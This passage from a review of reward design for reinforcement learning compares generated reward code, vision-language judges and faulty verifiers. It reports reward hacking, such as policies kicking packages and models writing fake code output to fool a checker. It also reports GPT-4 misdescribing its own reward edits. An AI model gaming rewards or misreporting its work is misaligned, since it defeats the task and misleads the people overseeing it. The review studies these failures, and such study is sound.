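| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the six were positive, and a real improvement of 15 points could easily go undetected in ten runs, so refinement may still help. But much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model about common faults before it writes anything.

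A simpler search did about as well as refinement. Haiku wrote two programs, the software picked the better one after a short trial, and Haiku revised it twice without any warnings. This method used the same number of model calls and training episodes as refinement, and averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both averages are higher than Haiku's with refinement, but again the differences were not significant.

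The reward-hacking warnings can also hurt performance. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing the warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. A useful shaping reward can look like hacking while the agent is still learning the early steps of a task, because both produce high reward with little success.

The problem was worse for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. That task has no success condition, so the software recorded a success rate of zero alongside an average reward of about 2,000 and reported reward hacking in every round. Haiku responded by repeatedly removing useful terms. When the researchers switched to warnings about falling or flat rewards, the false alarms stopped, but the refined programs still did no better than the first one.

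### Working code for the wrong goal

Like Eureka's search, refinement can't correct for anything that its measure of success leaves out.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Policies trained with Eureka's rewards got the package there 95% of the time, but by throwing or kicking it. Eureka had received the full instruction. The problem was its feedback, which consisted of success rates and statistics for each reward term. A throw and a push can look much alike in those numbers. In *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), a similar mistake led a robot to hit a nail with the handle of its hammer.

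Lee and colleagues' system, the Reward Design Agent, adds video to the feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5, which accepts images, first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward programs with a component for each one. After training, it receives images from three attempts by each policy, along with the value of every reward component at those moments. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The system keeps the program with the highest average score, whereas Eureka would choose by fitness score. GPT-5 then rewrites the most problematic subtask, if there is one, and revises the code to match.

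In one round on the package task, the humanoid leaned on the box and pushed it with its upper body. GPT-5 scored the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" at 0.5 and reported that contact was weak and uneven. It also noticed that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for hand contact. Its main change to the code was short:

```python
bilateral_contact = min(left_contact, right_contact)
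reward_box_forward = reward_box_forward_raw * bilateral_contact
reward_progress = reward_progress_raw * bilateral_contact
```

Each contact value lies between 0 and 1. If the value is 0.8 for the left hand and 0.1 for the right, the humanoid now gets a tenth of the reward for moving the box instead of all of it. A larger bonus for hand contact would have been weaker, because the humanoid could still earn the full reward for movement without using its hands.

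On this task, the policy moved the package reliably after the first round or two, when its alignment score was only 0.30. The score rose to nearly 0.70 over later rounds. Someone judging the policy only by its success would have had no reason to continue the search.

### How much the video helped

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for humanoid robots. They measured success with the benchmarks' own checks. Alignment is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a video of the policy follows the instruction.

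| Reward | ManiSkill, alignment | ManiSkill, success | HumanoidBench, alignment | HumanoidBench, success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | 52% |
| Dense reward written by people | 0.68 | 74% | 0.16 | 5% |
| Success check alone | 0.28 | 17% | 0.07 | 0% |

(The paper's text gives higher figures for the human-written rewards on HumanoidBench, 0.25 and 8%, but its results for individual tasks agree with the numbers in the table.)

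On the short tabletop tasks, the two automated methods performed similarly. On the humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent followed instructions better but completed the task less often. That could be acceptable, since throwing the package counts as a success even though nobody wanted the task done that way.

Much depends on whether the alignment scores are accurate, and they also came from a model. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, rated five videos of each policy, four times per video. Lee and colleagues chose it so that GPT-5 would not be used to evaluate its own output, but two models from the same company may make similar errors. Their method also selects rewards using a vision-language model's judgments, which gives it an advantage when another such model does the scoring. The paper reports no human ratings to check the scores against.

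The basketball task gives a reason to doubt the alignment scores. The humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. The Reward Design Agent's policies had an alignment score of 1.00 but a success rate of 0%. A score of 1.00 means that GPT-4.1 rated practically every video 5 out of 5, a rating its instructions reserved for videos in which the robot achieves all its goals. Lee and colleagues confirm that the policies had trouble with this task, because the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it. Without basketball, the average alignment on the humanoid tasks is 0.60 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.46 for Eureka, so the Reward Design Agent's lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

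Another experiment added the parts of the system one at a time on two tasks, the package and a charger the robot has to plug in. Eureka alone had an average alignment of 0.31. Starting each round from the best earlier policy raised it to 0.35, and adding the video analysis raised it to 0.82. Splitting the reward into subtasks raised it to 0.84 and apparently increased success from 83% to 100%. The increase in success is doubtful, because the paper's own results for the two tasks average 83% for the full system. The benefit of the video analysis is much larger and easier to believe, although it depends on the same GPT-4.1 scores.

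### Qualities that no variable measures

The code for the package task also has a problem in how it calculates hand contact. It uses the distance d from each hand to the middle of the box's rear face instead of measuring touch. It computes e^(−5d) and multiplies this by a factor that is close to 1 when the hand is behind the box. As a result, a hand hovering two centimetres behind the middle scores higher (about 0.89) than a hand pressed flat against the box 20 centimetres to one side (about 0.36).

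GPT-5 also had to express smooth, gentle pushing in numbers. One version of the code gives a reward when the box moves at about 0.4 metres per second without rotating much. These are sensible proxies, but a robot could slam into the box and still earn this reward by then pushing it at that speed.

GPT-5 was instructed to use only variables and functions that the environment already provided. So if two situations have the same values for every available variable, both now and earlier in the episode, more rounds of revision can't produce reward code that distinguishes them.

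Adding variables can help. The touch readings in Text2Touch let a reward depend on contact that positions alone would not reveal, and a force sensor would help measure gentleness. But the model can also misuse the extra information. When Wang and colleagues removed the plain-language event descriptions from KeyCorridor, average success rose from 55% to 87%. The descriptions seem to have led Haiku to write overly specific rules. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison used five runs per condition and separately generated programs.

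Cloth is a harder case because its shape has no short description. A cube's pose can be described by a position and an orientation, but a shirt can bend almost anywhere. Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that a reward for folding has to track many points on the cloth, and that these points can change from one fold to the next.

A simulator can make this manageable by exposing those points. *Sample Efficient Robot Learning with Structured World Models* (2022) describes a cloth-folding reward of this kind. It compares a grid of points on one half of the cloth with a grid on the other half, and amounts to

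r = −(sum of the distances between matching points) − (penalty for distance from the centre of the camera's view).

As the halves of the cloth come together, the distances between paired points shrink towards zero. The penalty stops the robot from dragging the cloth out of view. Code can therefore describe the shape of cloth quite well for a single fold, as long as something supplies the exact position of every point. The formula would still miss a small crease between the points, and a different fold would need different pairs.

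Ni and colleagues found that reward code worked well for rigid objects but was too limited for deformable ones such as cloth and rope. In their experiments, the code had access to some state variables but no ready-made formula like the one above.

### Tasks without a simulator

Outside a simulator, every variable in a reward program has to come from a sensor or from software that interprets sensor data. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that pulls a sleeve over a manikin's arm. Locating hand-chosen key points on the garment reliably from camera data was too difficult, so reward code would have had no dependable inputs.

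Researchers often make objects easier to measure in the laboratory. When Ni and colleagues moved their trained policies to a real robot arm, they used printed markers to locate rigid objects and tracked the corners of the cloth by colour. These methods are fine for an experiment but less practical for household laundry.

Another option is to choose a quantity that a camera can measure. *LaGarNet* (2025), a system for flattening garments, rejects a reward based on the distance between matching points of cloth because computing it requires complete information about the cloth. Its own reward uses the area the garment covers and its alignment with the goal, which should in principle work on real cloth. Coverage suits flattening because a spread-out shirt covers more of the table than a crumpled one, but it would be a poor measure of folding because a folded shirt and a crumpled one can cover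 the same area.

Like Eureka, most of the repairs described above depend on a fast simulator. For each humanoid task, the Reward Design Agent trained eight policies in each of five rounds, with 10 million steps per policy. A real robot taking 20 steps a second without a break would need about 230 days to complete those 400 million steps.

*A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation with VLM-Generated Iterative Keypoint Rewards* (2025) reconstructs a real scene in simulation and finds key points on the objects. A vision-language model then writes reward code that uses those points, the policy trains in the simulation, and the real robot runs the result. The reward stays readable, but it works only as well as the reconstruction. If a simulated cloth is stiffer than the real one, a reward could look good in training and fail on the robot.

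Venkataraman and colleagues abandoned reward code for the dressing task. They had a vision-language model compare pairs of images from existing recordings and trained a reward network on its answers. The network takes in point clouds, which are sets of surface points from a depth camera, so nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the sleeve matter. The system then learned a policy from the recordings alone.

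They report that this policy did better than the alternatives they tried. In a simulated test, a robot trained on recordings of random movements opened a drawer 91% of the time, compared with 99% when the simulator's own reward was available. But the reward comes from a network instead of a formula that a person could read, so if the network rewards the wrong way of pulling a sleeve, nobody can fix the mistake by editing a line of code.

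## Where directly supplied values fail

Judges also make mistakes, and the harm depends more on whether the agent can learn to cause those mistakes than on how often they happen.

### Errors that leave the order intact

The simplest case is a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct and pays 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe its errors with two numbers. The false-positive rate f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate n is the share of right answers that it rejects. If r is the intended reward, the expected reward is

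f + (1 − f − n) × r.

With f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favours right answers. Raising a policy's accuracy from 50% to 60% raises its average reward from 0.45 to 0.52, an increase of 0.07. With a perfect verifier, the increase would be 0.10. The verifier's errors multiply the increase by 1 − f − n, which is 0.7 here. If this factor is zero, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and if it is negative, wrong answers receive more.

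Errors like these mostly slow learning down. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a language model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

### Errors that the policy can cause

The formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers written in a certain style. Training would then make that style more common, because wrong answers in it earn 0.9 on average, while honest work earns 0.45 if it is right half the time and only 0.8 if it is always right.

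A check before training could easily miss this. If 1% of wrong answers use the style at first, the measured false-positive rate is 10.8% instead of 10%. Once all of them use it, the rate rises to 90%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They deliberately added faults to the program and used it to train two small language models. Random errors and wrongly rejected answers mostly delayed learning. When the program rejected everything written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

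Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", and in another, any answer that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 86% for the correct checker. A model can write "Certainly" and then calculate properly, but the models that learned to write "python" also wrote code and made up its output.

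Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, the average true advantage of answers that contain the trigger. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the same question. If a model is right 50% of the time overall but only 10% of the time when it writes the trigger, the conditional advantage is −0.4 before rescaling. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, while rare ones tended to disappear before they could do harm.

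A checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. When one checker accepted any number close enough to the right answer, above or below it, accuracy stopped improving early. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

Real judges have exploitable errors too. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges accept responses with no real content, and that training against one such judge on mathematics problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty answers. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies learned to exploit six of the eight after 68 to 478 training steps. A short experiment can therefore end before hacking begins, which may have happened in Baumli and colleagues' experiment.

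A stronger judge helps only partly. In one study in the survey, researchers retrained judges on the exploits they had found, which prevented all eight collapses they had seen. A new search then found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. In another study, judges that reasoned before scoring were harder to fool than those that did not, but the policies learned to write responses that also fooled the separate judge used for the final evaluation.

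Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to get past most plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. This remedy needs a reliable checker, which people usually lack when they use a judge.

### One exact reward and seven degraded versions

Researchers can rarely measure how far a reward is from the intended one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where they can. A list of security rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A language model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features caused each decision.

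The exact reward combines precision P, the share of named features that matter, with recall R, the share of the necessary features that the explanation names:

F₁ = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

If three features matter, a response that names exactly those three scores 1. A response that names eight features, including those three, has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.55. A response also loses points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

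The researchers then degraded this reward in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version. The model scored 0.731 before training. The table gives its exact score afterwards on rule lists it had not seen, with two numbers where there were two training runs.

| Reward used in training | Fault | Exact score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language model as judge | May misread which features the explanation names | 0.865 |
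| Outdated rules | One rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | Misreads features at random | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | Misreads features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | Misreads features at random | 0.641 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | No penalty for extra features | 0.692 |
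| Sufficiency | Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The model hacked the recall and sufficiency rewards by naming more features. In one sufficiency run, the average number of features named rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the sufficiency reward ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. The decision-only reward failed because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned 1, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

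Six of the seven degraded rewards are programs, and programs caused all the serious damage. But their faults are easy to see in the formulas, and by reading the sufficiency reward, the researchers predicted before training that it would lead to padding. They also expected the model to hack the judge, because the judge's first scores were too high, and only testing showed that the model did not.

The judge's good result is weak evidence that judges are safe. Claude Haiku only identified which features each explanation named, and code calculated the rest of the reward. Also, only one training run used this judge.

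The researchers evaluate a verifier by its selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. This was 0.09 for the judge, about 0.21 for sufficiency, and 0.50 for the decision-only reward, which is no better than chance. In the first set of runs, the loss from training was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps that taught the model anything. When that product was the same, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

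In ten further runs with different software and models, the sufficiency reward lowered the exact score every time, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22.

### How well models score robots

Judging a robot from video is harder than picking out the features in an explanation. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of 14 kinds of robot. The models scored each attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (task fully completed). People had checked the reference scores.

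GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81, and Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. The weakest model was off by 1.61. For comparison, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. Accuracy also varied widely between sources. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another.

The researchers also trained their own judges. Most of the available recordings showed successes, so they created failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting it short. Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of all, 0.67. They then used it to train a real robot arm on two tasks and measured success over 20 attempts at each:

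| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Verdicts from a person | 75% | 90% |

Robots trained with a more accurate judge performed better here, and in simulation the correlation between the judge's accuracy and the robot's success was 0.83. The Gemini model made some basic errors, such as giving 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

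RoboReward 8B did less well in *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which tested models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. Models only had to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77%. RoboReward 8B reached 62%, less than the 68% of the general-purpose model it was built from. Its training evidently did not carry over to these recordings, perhaps because many of the failures in its training data were artificial.

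The models judged success well when it depended on which object had moved, but poorly when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its slot, none exceeded 60%. The researchers read some of Gemma 4's reasoning and found that the model, an open one from Google, tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. In one case the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. A policy could exploit this tendency by learning to look nearly successful, although FailBench did not train any policies.

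Requiring more certainty from the judge is a partial remedy. In *VLAW* (2026), a judge that answered only yes or no accepted too many failed attempts. Counting an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 removed many of these errors in a check of 40 attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues instead cropped the video to the relevant area, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points.

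They also took a majority vote among their three best models. The majority was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for the best model alone, at about three times the cost. It should have been right about 83% of the time if the models' errors were independent, but judges often make the same mistakes, which limits what a panel can add. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, and they found no tests of such panels in reinforcement learning.

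### Different outcomes with the same score

A judge can also fail by giving the same score to attempts that differ in quality. Many training methods compare several attempts at one task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If four failed attempts all get a 2, none is above average and the agent learns nothing from them, even if one came much closer than the others. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge's score adds no ranking information when it is constant within a group.

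*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports how often directly supplied scores tie in LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. Two Gemini models scored 2,046 descriptions of what happened in the game from 0 to 10. The stronger model gave 731 of them a 9 and 274 a 0. When the researchers paired descriptions that started from the same point in the game, half of the pairs had equal scores. When the model ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

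Direct comparisons were more accurate than scores for both models. The stronger model was better at ranking than the weaker one but slightly worse at scoring, because it so often gave scores at the extremes. Switching to a stronger judge can therefore make the scores less useful. When two outcomes were almost equally good, every method, including direct comparison, did little better than chance.

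Another option is to keep the scores but average them, weighting each possible score by the probability the judge assigns it, as direct RLAIF does. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that this can separate responses that would otherwise get the same score. It helps only if the judge's uncertainty reflects a real difference in quality.

### The wording of the goal

The same attempt can get a different reward when someone rephrases the goal. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave models 2,390 recordings of robots with several descriptions of the same goal, such as "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". They counted a contradiction if one wording led to a score of 1 or 2 and another to a 4 or 5. The table shows the share of recordings with at least one contradiction:

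| Model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Action rewritten as end result, or the reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 33% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |

These figures are higher than the risk from any single rewording, because each recording had at least five chances to produce a contradiction. A single rewording changed GPT-5.1's verdict 4% to 10% of the time. RoboReward 8B also had an advantage, since the recordings came from its own benchmark.

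Neither larger models nor written reasoning reliably reduced the problem. Stable scores could also be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores rarely contradicted each other but were off by about one point on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had almost the same average error but was much worse at picking the best of 20 attempts. Its picks had an average true score of 3.2, about the same as a random choice, while Claude's averaged 4.0.

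A project normally uses one wording throughout, so differences in wording wouldn't change the agent's scores from step to step. But the chosen wording may consistently favour the wrong attempts, as in the NetHack experiment, where one version of the prompt led to the hallucination trick. Jeung and colleagues reduced contradictions by averaging scores over five extra rewordings, which requires more calls to the model. They also trained a small model to score all rewordings alike, which cut its contradictions on the hardest kind of rewording from 20% to 6%.

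### When the model behind the judge changes

A judge that runs on a company's servers can change during a project, whereas a reward program stays the same until someone edits it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update models without changing the address that customers' software uses. According to *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), in the spring of 2026 OpenAI offered dated versions that users could keep using, but Anthropic and Google did not.

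A new version of a model can give very different verdicts from the old one. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared two versions each of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of the same scientific papers. From the earlier version to the later one, the acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points for Claude and 53 for Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

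Updating a judge model can make its scores stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that five updates to essay-marking models all changed how severe the marks were, but in no consistent direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that after the open model Mistral-Small went from version 3.1 to 3.2, it gave 93% of research proposals the same score. Used as rewards, such scores would leave an agent with almost nothing to learn from.

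These studies measured reviewing and marking, not reinforcement learning. If a new version only subtracts a point from every score, the change would hardly affect training that compares attempts within a group. It would matter more if the reward depends on a threshold or if the software mixes new scores with stored ones.

Keeping a downloaded copy of an open model prevents unannounced updates but does not guarantee identical answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a judge's verdicts can vary between runs even when the version is fixed, and that the amount of variation differs between versions.

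### The cost of a call at every step

How much a judge slows training depends on its size and how often the agent needs a reward. CLIP is small and fast. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), drawing the images and scoring them with CLIP at every step made training take 20% to 22% longer. In one environment, scoring every fourth step added only 6.5%.

Larger judge models have to score steps less often. Wu and colleagues, whose reward model scored every tenth step, also tried intervals of 5 and 16 steps. With the progress reward, the success rate was 57.8% at 5 steps, 58.9% at 10 and 56.8% at 16, differences small enough to be due to chance. With the comparison reward, success fell from 56.6% at 10 steps to 52.6% at 16, below the policy's 55.6% before reinforcement learning.

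The RoboReward experiments went further and scored each attempt only once, at the end. With attempts of up to 70 steps, their 6,000 training steps could need as few as 86 scoring calls. This saves a lot of computation but makes the reward sparse again.

When the agent is a large model, the judge may add little to the total training time. *Visual-ERM* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores a model's output by how it looks. A training step took 0.17 hours with this judge and 0.15 hours with simple text rules. Judges that score long videos take longer because they process many images and often generate written reasoning before giving a score. In four set-ups for training video generators, *StageBreaker* (2026) found that scoring the videos and updating the generator together took 63% to 75% of the time.

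## How people inspect and correct each form

To correct a reward, people have to notice a fault, find its cause, and fix it without breaking something else. Calling reward code "inspectable" can make it sound easier to correct than it is, because the word covers all three steps. People mostly notice faults by watching the trained agent, which they can do whatever form the reward takes. Code helps more with finding the cause and fixing it.

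### One fault in both forms

Suppose a simulated robot arm has to put a cube in a box. It starts beside the cube, and an episode ends when the cube is in the box or after 200 steps. The reward program returns the total and a record of its parts:

```python
def reward_fn(near, cube_in_box):
    parts = {"near": near, "done": 5.0 if cube_in_box else 0.0}
    return sum(parts.values()), parts
```

The value `near` is 1 when the gripper touches the cube and falls towards 0 as the gripper moves away. After training, the arm hovers beside the cube with `near` at 0.9 and never picks it up.

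A person can easily see the fault in a video and find the likely cause in the log of reward terms. A typical episode earns 180 from `near` and nothing from `done`. With γ = 0.99, hovering has a return of about 78. An arm that stays just as close to the cube but delivers it on step 50 has a return of about 39, because it stops earning `near` once it finishes the task.

One repair is to reward only changes in closeness, by replacing `near` in the record with `0.99 * near - last_near`. Hovering then earns −0.009 per step. Before retraining, software can run the new program on recorded episodes, where hovering now has a return of about −0.8 and delivery about 2.7. Anyone who compares the two versions of the file can see that `done` is still worth 5. But nobody can be sure what the retrained policy will do. With less reward for staying close, the arm may take much longer to learn to grasp, or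 it may find another trick that no recorded episode contains.

Now suppose that the reward is a score from 0 to 10 that a vision-language model gives each image for how well the arm is doing. The model gives 7 to images of the gripper beside the cube. A person can see the same hovering as before in the video and can see from the stored scores that it is rewarded, but there is no line of code that explains the 7. The model may count closeness as progress, misclassify contact as a grasp, or classify the cube as inside the box because of the camera angle. To find out, a person has to collect misjudged images and test how the scores change when, for example, they move the camera or take the box out of the scene.

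If closeness turns out to be the cause, the person can add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Give at most 2 until the cube has left the table", or add a few scored examples. The person then rescores old episodes to check that scores for the hovering images have dropped and the others have not changed. Rescoring 100 episodes of 200 images takes 20,000 calls, or a little over two hours at 0.4 seconds each. The person also has to replace any stored scores, or training will mix old and new ones. With a preference-trained network, somebody has to collect new comparisons and retrain it before rescoring anything.

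Rescoring shows how the new prompt changes scores only for the images in the sample. With the edited line of code, a reader can work out the value for any state the arm could reach, including states that no policy has visited. Sodhi and colleagues, who developed ARGO, say it is unclear whether editing a rubric reliably changes the trained policy.

People can also fix hovering without changing the judge, by rewarding the discounted change in its score. Ordinary code computes this reward, so some faults that seem to belong to a judge are as easy to find and edit as a line in a reward program.

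### Plain-language feedback in Text2Reward

Xie and colleagues tested human corrections on Stack Cube, a task in which a robot arm has to place cube A on cube B and let go. They started from three programs GPT-4 wrote with a worked example and three it wrote without one, and gave two rounds of feedback. The person giving feedback saw videos and a learning curve but no code. GPT-4 then received its old program, a description of what the robot did, and the person's advice.

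In the example printed in full, the first reward program gave 5 per step once cube A rested on cube B and the gripper had let go. The robot stacked the cube but kept holding it. The person wrote that the robot should release the cube, and GPT-4 changed the reward to about 5 for a stacked cube and 10 for one the robot had released. After retraining, the robot succeeded some of the time. The person then asked for a denser reward to make success more reliable.

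Reading the first program would probably not have revealed this fault, because the program already gave a higher reward for letting go of the stacked cube. Holding it earned at most about 3 per step. A likely cause is that the reward fell to about 1 whenever the cube wobbled during the release, and the robot rarely got past that dip. The video showed the fault but not its cause, and GPT-4 found a change that helped.

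The last revision also contains a bonus that the robot can never collect. One line would add 3 for releasing a cube that is in place and at rest, but the program reaches that line only while the robot is still holding the cube, so it only subtracts 3 for holding on. Someone could catch this by reading the code but not by watching the robot.

Feedback raised success from about zero to nearly 100% when the original prompt included a worked example, but programs written without an example improved less. Xie and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, and they did not test how well GPT-4 would have done with two more attempts and no advice. The experiment therefore shows that the feedback loop can work, but not how much the comments contributed or whether ordinary users would give equally useful ones.

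In another test, the instruction was to make a four-legged robot called Ant lie down. The robot did, but the user wanted its body the other way up. After the user added one sentence about the orientation, GPT-4 wrote a reward that produced the right pose. The first program was a valid reading of the instruction, and the user discovered what the instruction had left out by seeing the result. The user could have discovered this just as easily with a judge.

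### Four comments on a humanoid's gait

Ma and colleagues used feedback for a quality that Eureka's fitness score ignored, a natural way of running. GPT-4 wrote one program per round instead of 16, and a person's comment replaced the automatic report on training. The whole exchange took four comments:

| What the person commented on | What GPT-4 changed |
| --- | --- |
| The robot moves in forward squat jumps | Added rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping |
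| It walks like a duck, with a very low torso | Doubled the reward for an upright torso, and added a reward for height and a penalty for a low torso |
| It hops on one foot | Added penalties for uneven use of the legs and fast rotation, but removed both height terms |
| The penalty for a low torso has disappeared | Restored the penalty, but not the reward for height |

The first three comments describe behaviour. The fourth is about the code, and is the best example in either experiment of readable code helping somebody. GPT-4 had dropped the penalty without mentioning it, and the person noticed before the duck walk could return. The reward for height was also missing, but the person did not ask for it, and it stayed out of the final program. A language model that rewrites a whole program can easily undo an earlier repair, so somebody has to compare the two versions to be as certain of what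 changed as they would be after editing a single line.

The penalty for jumping had a fault that none of the comments mention. It is supposed to apply when both feet are off the ground, which the code tests by checking whether observations 54 and 55 are zero. In the observation code that Ma and colleagues print for this robot, those two numbers are forces at joints, and the force-sensor readings start at number 75. The code also adds up the count across all the simulated copies of the robot, so each copy's reward includes a penalty for what the others did. The penalty stayed in the program through every later revision, but the robot's gait improved anyway, so the person had no reason to look for a fault.

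Ma and colleagues showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the robot trained with the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments. This is good evidence that a few sentences can steer a reward towards something the fitness score leaves out. However, it comes from one sequence of comments on one task, and the students judged only how the robots ran.

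### Starting from a reward that people wrote

People can also contribute a program. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues removed unused variables from a human-written reward and split it into named parts so that the software could report on each one. They then replaced Eureka's first program with this reward and let the search continue as usual. On every Dexterity task they selected, the resulting reward beat both the human-written one and the one from Eureka's usual search, even when the human-written reward was poor. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

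In one task, two robot hands have to pass an object from one palm to the other. The human-written reward was

exp(−10d − 0.2θ),

where d is the object's distance from its target position and θ is its angle from the target orientation. According to the training report, θ hardly changed during training. GPT-4 announced that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part as it was. Its new formula comes to

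exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ).

This makes the reward half as sensitive to rotation and more sensitive to distance, although the plan was to increase sensitivity to rotation and leave sensitivity to distance unchanged. Success still rose from 33% to 64%. A reviewer who relied on GPT-4's explanation would have approved an edit that was never made. Doing the arithmetic would have exposed the discrepancy, but it might also have led the reviewer to reject a better reward.

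Ma and colleagues also print a human-written reward next to Eureka's for a task in which two hands push two blocks to separate goals. The human version is cluttered with disabled lines from earlier attempts, and Eureka's is much tidier. But Eureka's version measures the distance from one object's position to both goals, which is odd for a task with two blocks. Ma and colleagues did not test whether people find more faults in tidy code.

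### How well people judge a reward by reading it

Designers mostly create rewards by trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite a survey by Serena Booth and colleagues, from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they used this method and 89% said their rewards were less than optimal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same practice in all eight publications whose researchers described their reward design. They had adjusted the rewards by hand until the policy looked satisfactory.

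A designer who adjusts a reward by trial and error until one algorithm learns the task can end up with a reward that works only for that algorithm and those settings, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Overfitting is hard to spot in a published reward, partly because the code rarely includes everything that affects learning. Of ten driving papers in the 2021 study, only one fully specified the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step.

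In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people can tell a good reward from a bad one. They used Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a few numbers define the whole function.

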